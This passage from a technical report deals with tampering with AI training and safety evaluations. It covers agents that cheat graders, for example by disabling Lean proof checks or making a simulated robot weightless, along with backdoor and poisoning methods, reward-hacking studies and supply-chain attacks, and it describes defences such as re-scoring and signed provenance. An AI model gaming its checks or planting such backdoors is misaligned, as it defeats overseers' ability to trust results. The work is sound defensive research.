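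Zheng and colleagues also measured how much ordinary isolation would have helped in the cases they had collected. Moving the grader to a separate environment removed 82 to 95% of the exposure to four kinds of flaw: visible answers, changes to the grader, undeclared files and forged scores. Neither this nor any other isolation measure they tested helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass, or with passes that don't mean the agent did the task.

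In one mathematics task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. The grader correctly rebuilt the proof in a clean environment, but the agent's file contained a setting that turned off part of the checking, so an invalid proof passed. A grader should use its own settings and reject any submission that would change them.

In another task, the agent had to program a two-legged robot to walk, jump and run in a simulation. The program it submitted rewrote the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. This change happened only when the grader ran the program, so the agent hadn't touched the description during its own run. BenchShield caught the trick because an AI auditor read the program and the history of the agent's edits.

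BenchShield can also distinguish between a task that allows cheating and a run in which the agent cheated. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs. BenchShield classified 126 and was right 96% of the time. A model that read only the agent's own record of its actions was right 36% of the time. BenchShield didn't label any of the cheating runs as honest. But of the 50 runs where the agent had worked properly on a flawed task, it wrongly labeled three as cheating and left ten unclassified.

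BenchShield may be less accurate in everyday use, because the cheating runs in its test replayed exploits that the researchers had already studied, and the other runs followed the official solutions or hints based on them. It also works only with tasks in the BenchFlow framework's format, so a laboratory that uses Inspect would have to convert its tasks first.

The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, or up to $10,000 for an evaluation with 1,000 runs. The part that needs no AI model takes less than two minutes, so a laboratory could apply it to every run and use the AI auditors only for results that affect a release. A person should review any accusation before changing a score, because an auditor can make mistakes and, as Houlamy and colleagues warn, an agent could write misleading text into its own record.

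Abdelnabi and colleagues propose an easier check that works with any harness. Evaluators can hide random values, called canaries, in places an agent has no reason to read, such as next to the stored answers. If a canary turns up in the agent's work, the agent has read something it shouldn't have. Canaries take almost no effort to add and should rarely cause a false alarm, but they won't catch an agent that reads the answers without copying the canary.

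## From a tampered tool to a corrupted model or safety result

Several kinds of tool shape what a model learns, including graders whose outputs are used as training rewards. An attacker who alters one of these tools can change the model without gaining access to the finished weights.

### Routes into a training run

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. A data loader picks a batch of examples, the model processes them, and the loss code calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's answers were from the right ones. The software then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. In the simplest case, it replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment.

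Tampering can affect every part of this formula. The data loader and the loss code determine g, and the optimizer applies the update. A saved checkpoint supplies w when a run resumes. Random numbers set the starting weights and the order of the data. An attacker might use any of these to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

A malicious data loader can plant a backdoor without changing any training examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that only reorders ordinary training images. The attacker calculates the gradient that images containing the trigger would produce, then looks for a batch of ordinary images with a similar gradient. Three to five such batches were enough to plant the backdoor in most models. A hash of the dataset would not reveal the attack,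 because every image is intact. The laboratory could instead have a separate program calculate the order from the recorded random seed and compare it with the order the run used.

Loss code gives an attacker even more freedom, because it can generate new training examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered this code so that it added a trigger to copies of the training inputs and paired them with answers the attacker had chosen. The total loss was then a₁ × (loss on the real task) + a₂ × (loss on the attacker's task). An algorithm recalculated a₁ and a₂ during training so that the model did well on both tasks. The attacker therefore didn't need to see the data or the model. In one demonstration, a model that counted faces in photographs also learned to recognise particular people.

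At the time, the tests in popular training libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Better tests would give the code known inputs and compare the result with a value calculated elsewhere, allowing for small differences between processors. These tests should run late in training as well as at the start, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code could stay idle until the model had nearly finished learning.

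Reward code plays a similar role in reinforcement learning, and it often contains errors that nobody planted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 programming solutions from a public training set that included only solutions that had passed their tests. In 169 cases, the solution behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the task described. A model reviewed these cases and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873 solutions, to be wrong fixes. One solution recognised the random seeds that the tests used and looked up its answers in a table. A second model agreed on 56 of those 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, but no person checked either review.

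A few deliberate errors would be hard to notice among so many honest ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the training run, despite an audit of the training environments beforehand. Even rare errors can matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that when 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contained cheating, models learned to cheat and did so again during reinforcement learning. Their tasks were simple number puzzles, so the share needed may differ for real programming work.

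Security teams pay less attention to random numbers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists what an attacker could gain by controlling them. For instance, giving a model identical starting weights stops it from learning, and biasing which parts of the network are switched off during training can make it perform badly on certain groups. Some libraries set the seed from a fixed string or the system clock, which makes it predictable. A laboratory can draw the seed from a secure source and record it so that researchers can still repeat the run.

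Tampered random numbers can falsify a safety result even if the model is untouched. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times to certify that small changes won't alter a model's answer. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on this method that can make a model appear more robust than it is by changing one in every 64 bits that the random number generator produces.

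The evidence on optimizer code and the software around it comes from accidental bugs, not attacks. *TTrace* (2025) reproduces 11 silent bugs, which give wrong results without an error message, in two NVIDIA libraries for training models on many processors. It also reports three new ones in the latest stable releases. Such bugs can make the finished model less accurate. A saboteur could do more, because the optimizer writes directly to the weights, and a tampered one could in principle insert a backdoor prepared in advance.

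An attacker with access to shared storage can also edit the weights in a checkpoint directly, even if the file is in a safe format such as safetensors. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors made by reprogramming dormant neurons, parts of the network that normally do little. Claude Opus 5.5 had up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited checkpoints, without the original for comparison, and declared 47 of them clean.

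Comparing hashes is a much better check when the laboratory has a trusted record of the original. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a program that checks every part of a checkpoint against a signed list of hashes before loading it. In a test on a full-sized model, the program accepted the genuine file and identified exactly the six blocks of weights that an attack had changed. The program can't help if the checkpoint was already malicious when someone signed the list.

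### What ordinary monitoring would show

Researchers usually watch the loss, the reward, training speed and scores on a few benchmarks. Crude sabotage tends to show up in these measures, though staff may mistake it for a failed experiment. The table gives likely examples for each route.

| Tampered part | Probably visible | Probably invisible | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Large amounts of corrupted text | A few hundred planted documents, or a new order | Compare the examples used with an independent list |
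| Loss code | Much slower training steps | A backdoor added near the end | Test exact loss values early and late |
| Reward code | A sudden jump in reward | A gradual rise as the model learns to cheat | Re-score samples with a separate grader |
| Random numbers | A model that fails to learn | A slight bias in the noise or data order | Run statistical tests on the numbers |
| Optimizer | Spikes in the loss | A slightly worse model | Repeat some steps with clean software |
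| Checkpoint | A jump in the loss when training resumes | Edits that matter only with a trigger | Compare hashes before loading |

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data, ε, grew. The damage roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Bulk poisoning is therefore measurable, but the paper measured it by comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. A laboratory training one very large model has no clean version to compare it with, so its staff would have to notice that the loss was slightly higher than they had predicted.

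Quick checks before training also miss many problems. *torchtest2* (2026) introduces a tool that tests whether a model can learn properly. Such a tool could not catch 15 of 18 silent errors from a public collection, because they were in places such as the data loader, the training loop or the software that links processors.

*PoTS* (2025) proposes repeating individual training steps. A verifier takes the weights from before a step, repeats it with the same batch, settings and seeds, and measures the distance between the two sets of new weights. If the original step was not tampered with, the distance should be no larger than hardware rounding can produce. The verifier needs a clean copy of the software, since a second copy of a tampered optimizer would make the same wrong update. It also has to work out which batch should have come next, because repeating the step with a malicious recorded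 batch would produce matching weights. Repeating every step would double the computation needed for training, so a laboratory would normally check a random selection.

### Known cases of sabotage

The clearest known case of someone sabotaging training from inside the tools happened in the summer of 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August because the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a translation of the company's statement in Futurism. The project belonged to the team that develops ByteDance's advertising technology. The company also reported the intern's conduct to the relevant university and to industry associations, according to South China Morning Post.

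ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. According to TechNode (2024), online posts had put the damage at more than 8,000 processors and millions of dollars, which the company called exaggerated. The headline of Rogelberg (2024) gave a figure of $10 million.

The method and motive remain allegations. People on social media said the intern had used malicious code. In November, ByteDance sued a former doctoral intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that those models were unaffected. No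 judgment in the case seems to have been reported.

The case is good evidence that an insider can disrupt training, but it doesn't show which route is most dangerous because ByteDance hasn't publicly identified the tools involved. If the dates in the lawsuit are right, the tampering went on for weeks. Another insider caused obvious damage. According to OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an AI-generated summary, an engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data to free up space for himself. A court sent him to prison.

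There is very little public evidence that outside attackers have altered a model's training or a safety evaluation. Published accounts of the attacks on LiteLLM, Cursor, Fireworks, METR and Braintrust describe stolen or exposed credentials, stolen data and malware for stealing more, but none describes a changed model or safety score. The agents that altered evaluation settings at OpenAI in July 2026 were models under test, not outside attackers.

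Confirmed cases of tampering are rare, but this is only weak reassurance, because a forged score is harder to notice than a theft. Some attackers, including those who took over Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency, had enough access to tamper with training. With few confirmed cases to study, most of what we know about the effects of tampering comes from experiments.

### How 250 documents changed a model

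In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how little poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), each on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared.

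One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

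Producing nonsense is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained models to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a victim's computer.

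The largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and almost never did so without the trigger. Its average score on general benchmarks after the first stage of training was 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the attack. The 0.1% poison rate is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

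An outsider would first have to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public websites. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final data. A tampered data loader could add the 250 documents after all the filtering, and the stored dataset would still look clean.

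The studies have conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over another, and after further training on clean conversations, larger models kept less of this preference. The difference may come from the trigger, because clean conversations rarely contain it and training on them therefore does little to remove the response. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, so neither can settle what would happen in those.

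### How a faulty reward can change wider behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in the programming environments it uses for real training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave models information about possible cheats, either in their instructions or through invented documents added to their training data. The researchers then trained the models on tasks whose graders accepted those cheats. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

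If this result holds generally, one bad grader could do much more than teach a model to write poor code. Replications have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to repeat it with four publicly available models. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model could invent evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. One version did so in 65% of attempts, although its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports cheating without severe misbehaviour elsewhere.

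Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the effect, using a grader much like one a saboteur might create. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that a correct program would fail but a cheating one could pass. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they behaved worse in unrelated tests than before. Models trained with the loopholes closed did not show this change.

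Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the wider harm. This method, called inoculation prompting, had also worked for Anthropic, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents. The model gave answers approving of cheating as a way to find flaws, yet after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Asking a model about its values may therefore not reveal how a faulty reward has changed it.

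Inoculation prompting also requires the laboratory to know that the model might cheat. If someone has secretly altered the grader, the researchers will see rewards rising and may think training is going well. They can detect the tampering by rescoring some of the rewarded work with a separate grader.

### Re-scoring a safety evaluation

The same check can reveal a falsified safety result. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 1,000 dangerous requests and won't release it if more than 5% of the transcripts fail. In truth, 80 fail, or 8%. A tampered grader changes 32 of these failures to passes and reports only 48, or 4.8%, so the model appears to meet the limit.

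A second team now picks m transcripts at random, scores them independently and compares each label with the original. Each pick has a 3.2% chance of carrying an altered label, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.032)ᵐ. Checking 20 transcripts gives a 48% chance, and checking 93 gives about 95%. The formula assumes the team can pick the same transcript twice, and the chance is slightly higher if it can't. At ten minutes each, 93 transcripts would take one person about two working days.

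The team has to compare individual labels as well as overall failure rates. In a sample of 93, it would expect about seven true failures, compared with the four or five the tampered grader reported. A difference that small could easily be due to chance if the two graders had scored different samples, but when they score the same sample, someone can investigate each label on which they disagree.

Some disagreements will be honest, especially when the grader is a language model. Rajan's two reviewers disagreed about whether a programming fix was wrong in about a fifth of the cases they both judged. Honest mistakes should usually go in both directions, whereas a grader designed to make a model look safe will only turn failures into passes. One suspicious label is enough to justify re-scoring the whole evaluation. The second grader may also miss some altered labels. If it caught only 60% of them,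 the team would need about 155 transcripts for the same 95% chance.

Sampling works less well when the true result is close to the limit. With 52 real failures, an attacker could get the rate down to 4.9% by changing three labels. The team would have to check about 630 of the 1,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the changed labels. For a result this close, re-scoring every transcript makes more sense.

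The calculation also assumes that the second score is independent. If both teams use the same tampered grader package, it will change the same 32 labels for both, and they will find no disagreement however many transcripts they check. Installing the package on a new machine doesn't help if the published version is malicious. Two different graders can also share a weakness, such as a compromised gateway that both use to send transcripts to a judge model. The gateway can then alter both sets of verdicts. If the attacker edited the stored transcripts before either team read them, both graders may correctly pass the false text.

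The second team should therefore use different grading software on a separate machine, with its own connection to any judge model. The team also needs a copy of the model's answers, saved as they arrived, before the grader could change them. People can score some transcripts by hand, which is slow but avoids most of the shared software.

Someone should choose the sample of transcripts without using the harness, and only after the grader has recorded all its labels. If a tampered harness chooses the sample, it can leave out the 32 altered transcripts. A fixed random seed creates the same problem, because the grader can compute in advance which transcripts the team will check and label those correctly.

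## Signed build records and the SLSA framework

A team that re-scores an evaluation has to know that its grading software is genuine and that nobody has edited the transcripts since the run. Signed records can help with both. Software projects already use them for packages and container images, and a laboratory could use them for evaluation results too.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

SHA-256, the usual way to compute a hash, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. But a hash is useful only to someone who got the correct number from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

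A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. To sign a file f with hash H(f), the publisher computes s = Sign(private key, H(f)). Anyone can run Verify(public key, H(f), s), which succeeds only if the private key produced s for that exact hash. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to the private key signed the file. It does not show how the file was made, and an automated pipeline will sign whatever it has just built.

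Provenance is a record of how a file was built. It typically contains the finished file's hash, the build system's identity, the source repository and the commit hash of the source code. The build system signs the record to turn it into an attestation, and a user can compare each entry with what she expected.

### The build levels

SLSA 1.2 has one set of levels for builds and another for source code. SLSA's *Build* describes the build levels, which run from 0 to 3.

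| Build level | Requirement | Tampering it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Anyone with access can alter the build or the package |
| 1 | A record of who built the package, how, and from what main input | None reliably, but it helps catch mistakes | An attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build | An attacker may interfere with the build itself |
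| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Changes during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials | The platform may correctly build malicious source code |

Under SLSA, Level 0 is suitable for test software that a developer builds and runs on one machine. Many evaluation harnesses probably start this way. A laboratory should move a harness to a higher level once managers rely on its scores.

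Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that is missing from the official repository. At Level 2, forging the record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. That is useful against an insider who might otherwise pass off a change to a grader as a mistake.

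Level 3 addresses threats like the poisoned Trivy scanner, which ran inside LiteLLM's pipeline and could read its publishing token. On a Level 3 platform, a malicious scanner can't reach the key that signs provenance. It might still steal a publishing token, but a package uploaded with that token would have no valid provenance. However, existing build platforms usually need significant changes to reach Level 3.

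A level indicates how hard it is to forge the record, not whether the record names the right source. SLSA illustrates the difference with two older attacks. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the software. Provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build. In the Great Suspender attack, the attacker published software that wasn't built from its supposed source. A trustworthy build server would have recorded the real source, but users would have had to check the record to notice. LiteLLM's March release resembles the Codecov case, and its October release resembles The Great Suspender.

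### The source levels

SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 and brought them back in 1.2 as a separate track. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a preserved history and a record of how each revision was made. Level 3 requires the project to enforce its technical controls continuously, and Level 4 requires two people to review every change to protected branches.

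Continuous enforcement is the requirement most relevant to the October attack, in which the attacker switched off the release repository's restrictions. If the source system had recorded that gap, the attacker's revision would no longer have met Level 3, and a later check could have rejected it. The record would have needed to be somewhere the owner couldn't edit, or the attacker could have removed it too.

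Two-person review addresses a different threat, an insider who adds malicious code. SLSA's example is SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected money to himself. A second reader might have caught the change. A laboratory could also require two-person review for its grader code, where a few altered lines can change a safety result. However, reviewers get tired, and a subtle malicious change may look like a bug fix.

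### How to verify a release

Verification depends on expectations that the user has written down beforehand. She should get them from the project's established documentation or her own earlier review, because an attacker who controls a release can also write its release notes. She then checks the release in five steps:

1. Compute the downloaded file's hash and compare it with the hash in the signed record.
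2. Check the signature on the record, using a key or certificate she already trusts.
3. Compare the build system named in the record with the one the project normally uses.
4. Compare the source repository with the official one. A program should do this, because people easily miss a single added character.
5. Compare the revision with the commit that the project tagged and reviewed for this version.

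If any part of the record is missing, the release should fail. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by publishing a package without a record.

Few researchers will check the provenance of every package by hand. SLSA suggests that a registry could refuse uploads that didn't come from the official repository, or that the installer could refuse packages from unknown builders. A laboratory can also run the check on its private mirror, once for everybody. This work grows little with the number of packages, since many come from the same few build platforms. But somebody has to record the expected repository for each package, and many packages have no provenance to check.

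### The two LiteLLM releases

The table applies the procedure to both attacks.

| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Matches the registry's | Matches the registry's |
| Signature | None from LiteLLM's pipeline | Valid |
| Build system | Fails, because the attackers uploaded the files directly | Passes |
| Source repository | Fails, because there is no build record | Fails if the record names the lookalike repository |
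| Revision | Fails, because no matching tag exists | Fails |

The hashes match because the registry calculated them from the files the attackers uploaded. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that the malicious version in March was a normal upload to PyPI.

In March, a missing signature would not have alerted anyone, because users had no reason to expect one. LiteLLM began signing its container images only afterwards, with version 1.83.0-nightly. But the revision check would have worked. According to *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), neither malicious version had a tag or release on GitHub. A user could have noticed this in a minute, and an installer could have checked it automatically. An attacker who also had access to GitHub could have added a tag, but would then have had to point it at source code that people could compare with the package.

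LiteLLM later made this comparison for its older releases. It computed the SHA-256 hash of each published file, searched the file for signs of the malware and compared its contents with the corresponding commit. LiteLLM also had the security company Veria Labs independently review the last 20 versions. The audit found no tampering. Reconstructing provenance after the fact took people's time, and LiteLLM had stopped publishing new versions while they did it.

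The October release passes every check before the one on its source repository. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박, 2026) reports that the official source tag for version 1.107.0 contained no malicious files because the pipeline had built the release from the attacker's repository. A reviewer would therefore have approved the tagged code on GitHub and accepted the valid signature, even though the signed package contained different code.

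Singh compared the package's source archive with LiteLLM's public history file by file. The tag pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose settings file gave the version as 1.108.0. The archive instead matched a commit from 08:50, except for five changed files. Four had an extra line that also appeared in genuine releases. The fifth had a line added to make the build tool include a folder called "cook", which held the malware. The attacker had left this folder out of the source archive, so only that line was visible there. The ready-built packages, which most people install, contained three extra files.

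A strict comparison would thus have flagged October's release, but it would also have flagged LiteLLM's genuine releases because of the four harmless changes. Projects can avoid such false alarms by making builds reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same commit gets an identical file. This takes effort because compilers and packaging tools often insert timestamps or folder names, but afterwards any difference is worth investigating.

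### What LiteLLM's signatures covered

After March, LiteLLM signed its images with Cosign, a widely used signing tool, and a stored private key. The expected output in LiteLLM's instructions confirms that Cosign validated the signature's claims and that the signature matches LiteLLM's public key. It does not identify the source repository, so a user who followed the instructions in October would have had no warning.

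It's unclear whether any signed record of the October release listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source. The evidence for the lookalike repository comes from LiteLLM's investigation of its pipeline, and Singh's comparison supports it independently.

Users also needed a safe way to get the public key, which LiteLLM kept in its GitHub repository. LiteLLM recommended downloading it from an address containing a specific commit's hash, because a different key would have a different hash and therefore a different address. It also offered a more readable address with a release tag, which relied on GitHub's tag protection. An attacker with an owner's token could probably have turned that protection off and substituted another key.

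LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. A week later, it published the new key's fingerprint, a short hash that lets users check they have the right key. On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it had stopped using a stored key, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3.

Keyless signing still uses a key, but only for a few minutes. The release workflow creates a new key pair and asks GitHub for a signed statement of the workflow's identity. A certificate authority run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project, checks the statement and issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to that workflow. The workflow signs the image and discards the private key, so the pipeline's secrets include no permanent signing key for an attacker to copy. A public log records the signature, so the project can watch for unexpected ones.

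Keyless signing alone would probably not have exposed the October attack. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* includes a verification command, for a version released on 4 December, that requires a certificate for the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's "project-releaser" repository. In October, the attacker changed the release repository and ran the release from there, so the signature could have carried the expected identity. Users can also set Cosign to require a particular commit of the workflow, which would have revealed the change, but they would then have to update their settings each time the workflow legitimately changed.

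LiteLLM put testing and releasing in separate repositories to make release credentials harder to reach (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). This is sensible, but it can make build records less complete. Automatically generated provenance often names the repository that contains the workflow. If that workflow downloads its source from somewhere else, the record may omit the source's address, which is the most important one.

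LiteLLM could instead build the package in the genuine source repository, where the platform itself would record the source. The release repository would then publish only files with a valid record naming "BerriAI/litellm" and an approved commit. An owner could still switch off this check, so PyPI or the user's installer should repeat it. This follows SLSA's general principle that users should ask for explicit evidence about a package and not infer its safety from how a platform is set up. Much of LiteLLM's protection after March depended on platform settings, which the attacker changed in October.

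### Why two approvals didn't require two people

The LiteLLM attacker satisfied the temporary two-engineer rule alone by starting the release with one stolen token and approving it with another. GitHub checked that two accounts had acted but could not verify that two people had used them. Jensen and Wang also note that the attacker wanted to hide changes among "proper-seeming proposals and approvals".

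Requiring a second account adds little protection if the same theft can expose both. Suppose each engineer's token has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the same pipeline can read both tokens, one break-in exposes both, and the chance is about one in 100. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM collected both tokens with the same set of automated jobs, within about a minute.

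Under a better rule, each person would confirm the release on a separate hardware key, a small device that requires a touch and doesn't reveal its secret. The confirmation should cover the source repository, the revision and the file's hash, so that nobody can reuse it for another release. LiteLLM's usual rule, which tied the approving account to an office device, came closer, but it too depended on settings that the organisation's owner could change.

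The project could avoid depending on GitHub's settings by having two engineers sign the file's hash with their own hardware keys and making users' installers require both signatures. The organisation's owner could not cancel that rule. However, urgent fixes would take longer, and the project would need a safe way to replace a lost key. Two engineers could also still approve a malicious release, either by colluding or by signing what their screens show without checking it.

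### Tools for the remaining gaps

PyPI's Trusted Publishers closes the gap that the March attackers used. A project registers its repository and release workflow with PyPI. At each release, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the running workflow. If PyPI finds that the statement matches the registration, it issues an upload token that soon expires. Projects that switch should delete their old tokens, which can keep working. The system verifies which workflow is uploading but doesn't check whether its source code is right. PyPI (2026) therefore recommends using it alongside a secure release workflow and a second login step on every account connected with the project.

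Sigstore removes the stored key. It also makes it harder to sign a release secretly, but only if someone watches its public log. In October, even an attentive maintainer would have seen a signature from the usual pipeline, and might have noticed only that no release was planned that morning.

in-toto, an open framework for supply chain records, connects the steps of a process. The project owner signs a plan stating who may perform each step and how files pass from one step to the next. Each step then produces a signed list of the files it received and the files it made. A verifier could use these lists to confirm that the files a pipeline built were the same ones that it had tested. The framework also defines a common format for attestations, which SLSA's provenance uses. Writing and maintaining the plan takes work, and a plan that permits any source repository would have permitted the lookalike.

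Models need a different arrangement because a model usually consists of many files. Replacing only the tokenizer file, which defines how text is divided into tokens, could change how the model behaves even if the weights stayed the same. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a model-signing format in which the publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. The user can then detect changes made after signing, but has to read every file to do so, which takes a little over four minutes for a 500-gigabyte model on storage that reads two gigabytes a second. The signature doesn't show what data or code produced the weights. To show that, the laboratory needs a separate signed record of the training run.

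In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of its Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI. The profile addresses the organisation that produces these records, and extends ordinary software practices to training data and model weights. For example, it recommends checking the integrity of data before using it for training or testing. It is voluntary and doesn't define a signature format. Its breadth is useful because a laboratory can sign every package and still have no process for checking its datasets. SLSA offers its levels partly as a way to measure progress towards the NIST framework.

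### A signed record of an evaluation

Like a software build, an evaluation turns inputs into an output that other people rely on, so a laboratory can describe it in the same kind of record. The record would contain the following items.

| Item in the record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model's files | Whether the laboratory tested the model it intends to release |
| Versions and hashes of the harness, grader and their packages | Whether genuine software ran the test and scored it |
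| Hash of the dataset | Whether someone changed or removed questions |
| Settings, including instructions, attempts, time limits and any judge model | Whether the model had the conditions the test specifies |
| Sandbox image and network rules | Whether the agent had the intended tools and access |
| Raw transcripts, or their hashes, with a label for each | Whether someone edited an answer or verdict afterwards |
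| Crashed, skipped and repeated tasks | Whether the score leaves out inconvenient results |

If the laboratory does not want to publish its transcripts, especially those from tests of dangerous abilities, it can publish a single hash that commits it to all of them. A program hashes each transcript, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains. For 1,000 transcripts this takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A reviewer given one transcript and ten other hashes can recompute the published hash and confirm that the transcript belongs to the original set. Adding a random value to each transcript before hashing stops outsiders from guessing short transcripts.

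If the laboratory publishes this number before the second team chooses its sample, the team will notice any later edits to the chosen transcripts. It can then re-score the sample as described earlier, with more confidence that it is reading the originals. But the number must be computed from the separately saved copy of the answers. Otherwise, the signature may protect text that a tampered harness has already changed.

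Before each run starts, the laboratory should also register it in a log that nobody can erase. Otherwise, it could repeat an evaluation and sign only the result it liked. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lowest of five would on average be about 2.3 points below the true rate. The log would show the other four runs. Researchers start and abandon many runs for good reasons, so the laboratory should apply this rule only to evaluations that count towards a decision.

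Matching the tested model to the released one can be difficult. Laboratories often convert weights to a less precise number format to make a model cheaper to run, and the conversion changes the weights' hashes. The record would need a signed link between the two versions, and large conversions might require a new test. Customers who use the model over the internet can't compute the hash of its weights, so they would also need evidence from the machines that serve it.

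### Attestable audits

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the machine that signs it. A laboratory that controls the machine could sign a record of an evaluation that never took place. An outside auditor could run the evaluation instead, but the laboratory may not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *Attestable Audits*. The evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to inspect or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the code loaded there and signs the hash. Both parties inspect the code beforehand, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment produces a signed result without revealing either party's secret to the other. The team built a prototype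 and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a publicly available model.

The prototype shows that the approach works on ordinary question sets. Testing an agent would be harder, because the agent needs a sandbox, tools and perhaps a simulated network, and each would have to be inside the protected environment or have its own evidence. Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have broken this kind of hardware protection before. The method would still be valuable where a regulator and a laboratory don't trust each other enough to share a test and a model. For internal evaluations, a separate signing machine that the evaluation team can't change is an easier first step.

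### What provenance cannot show

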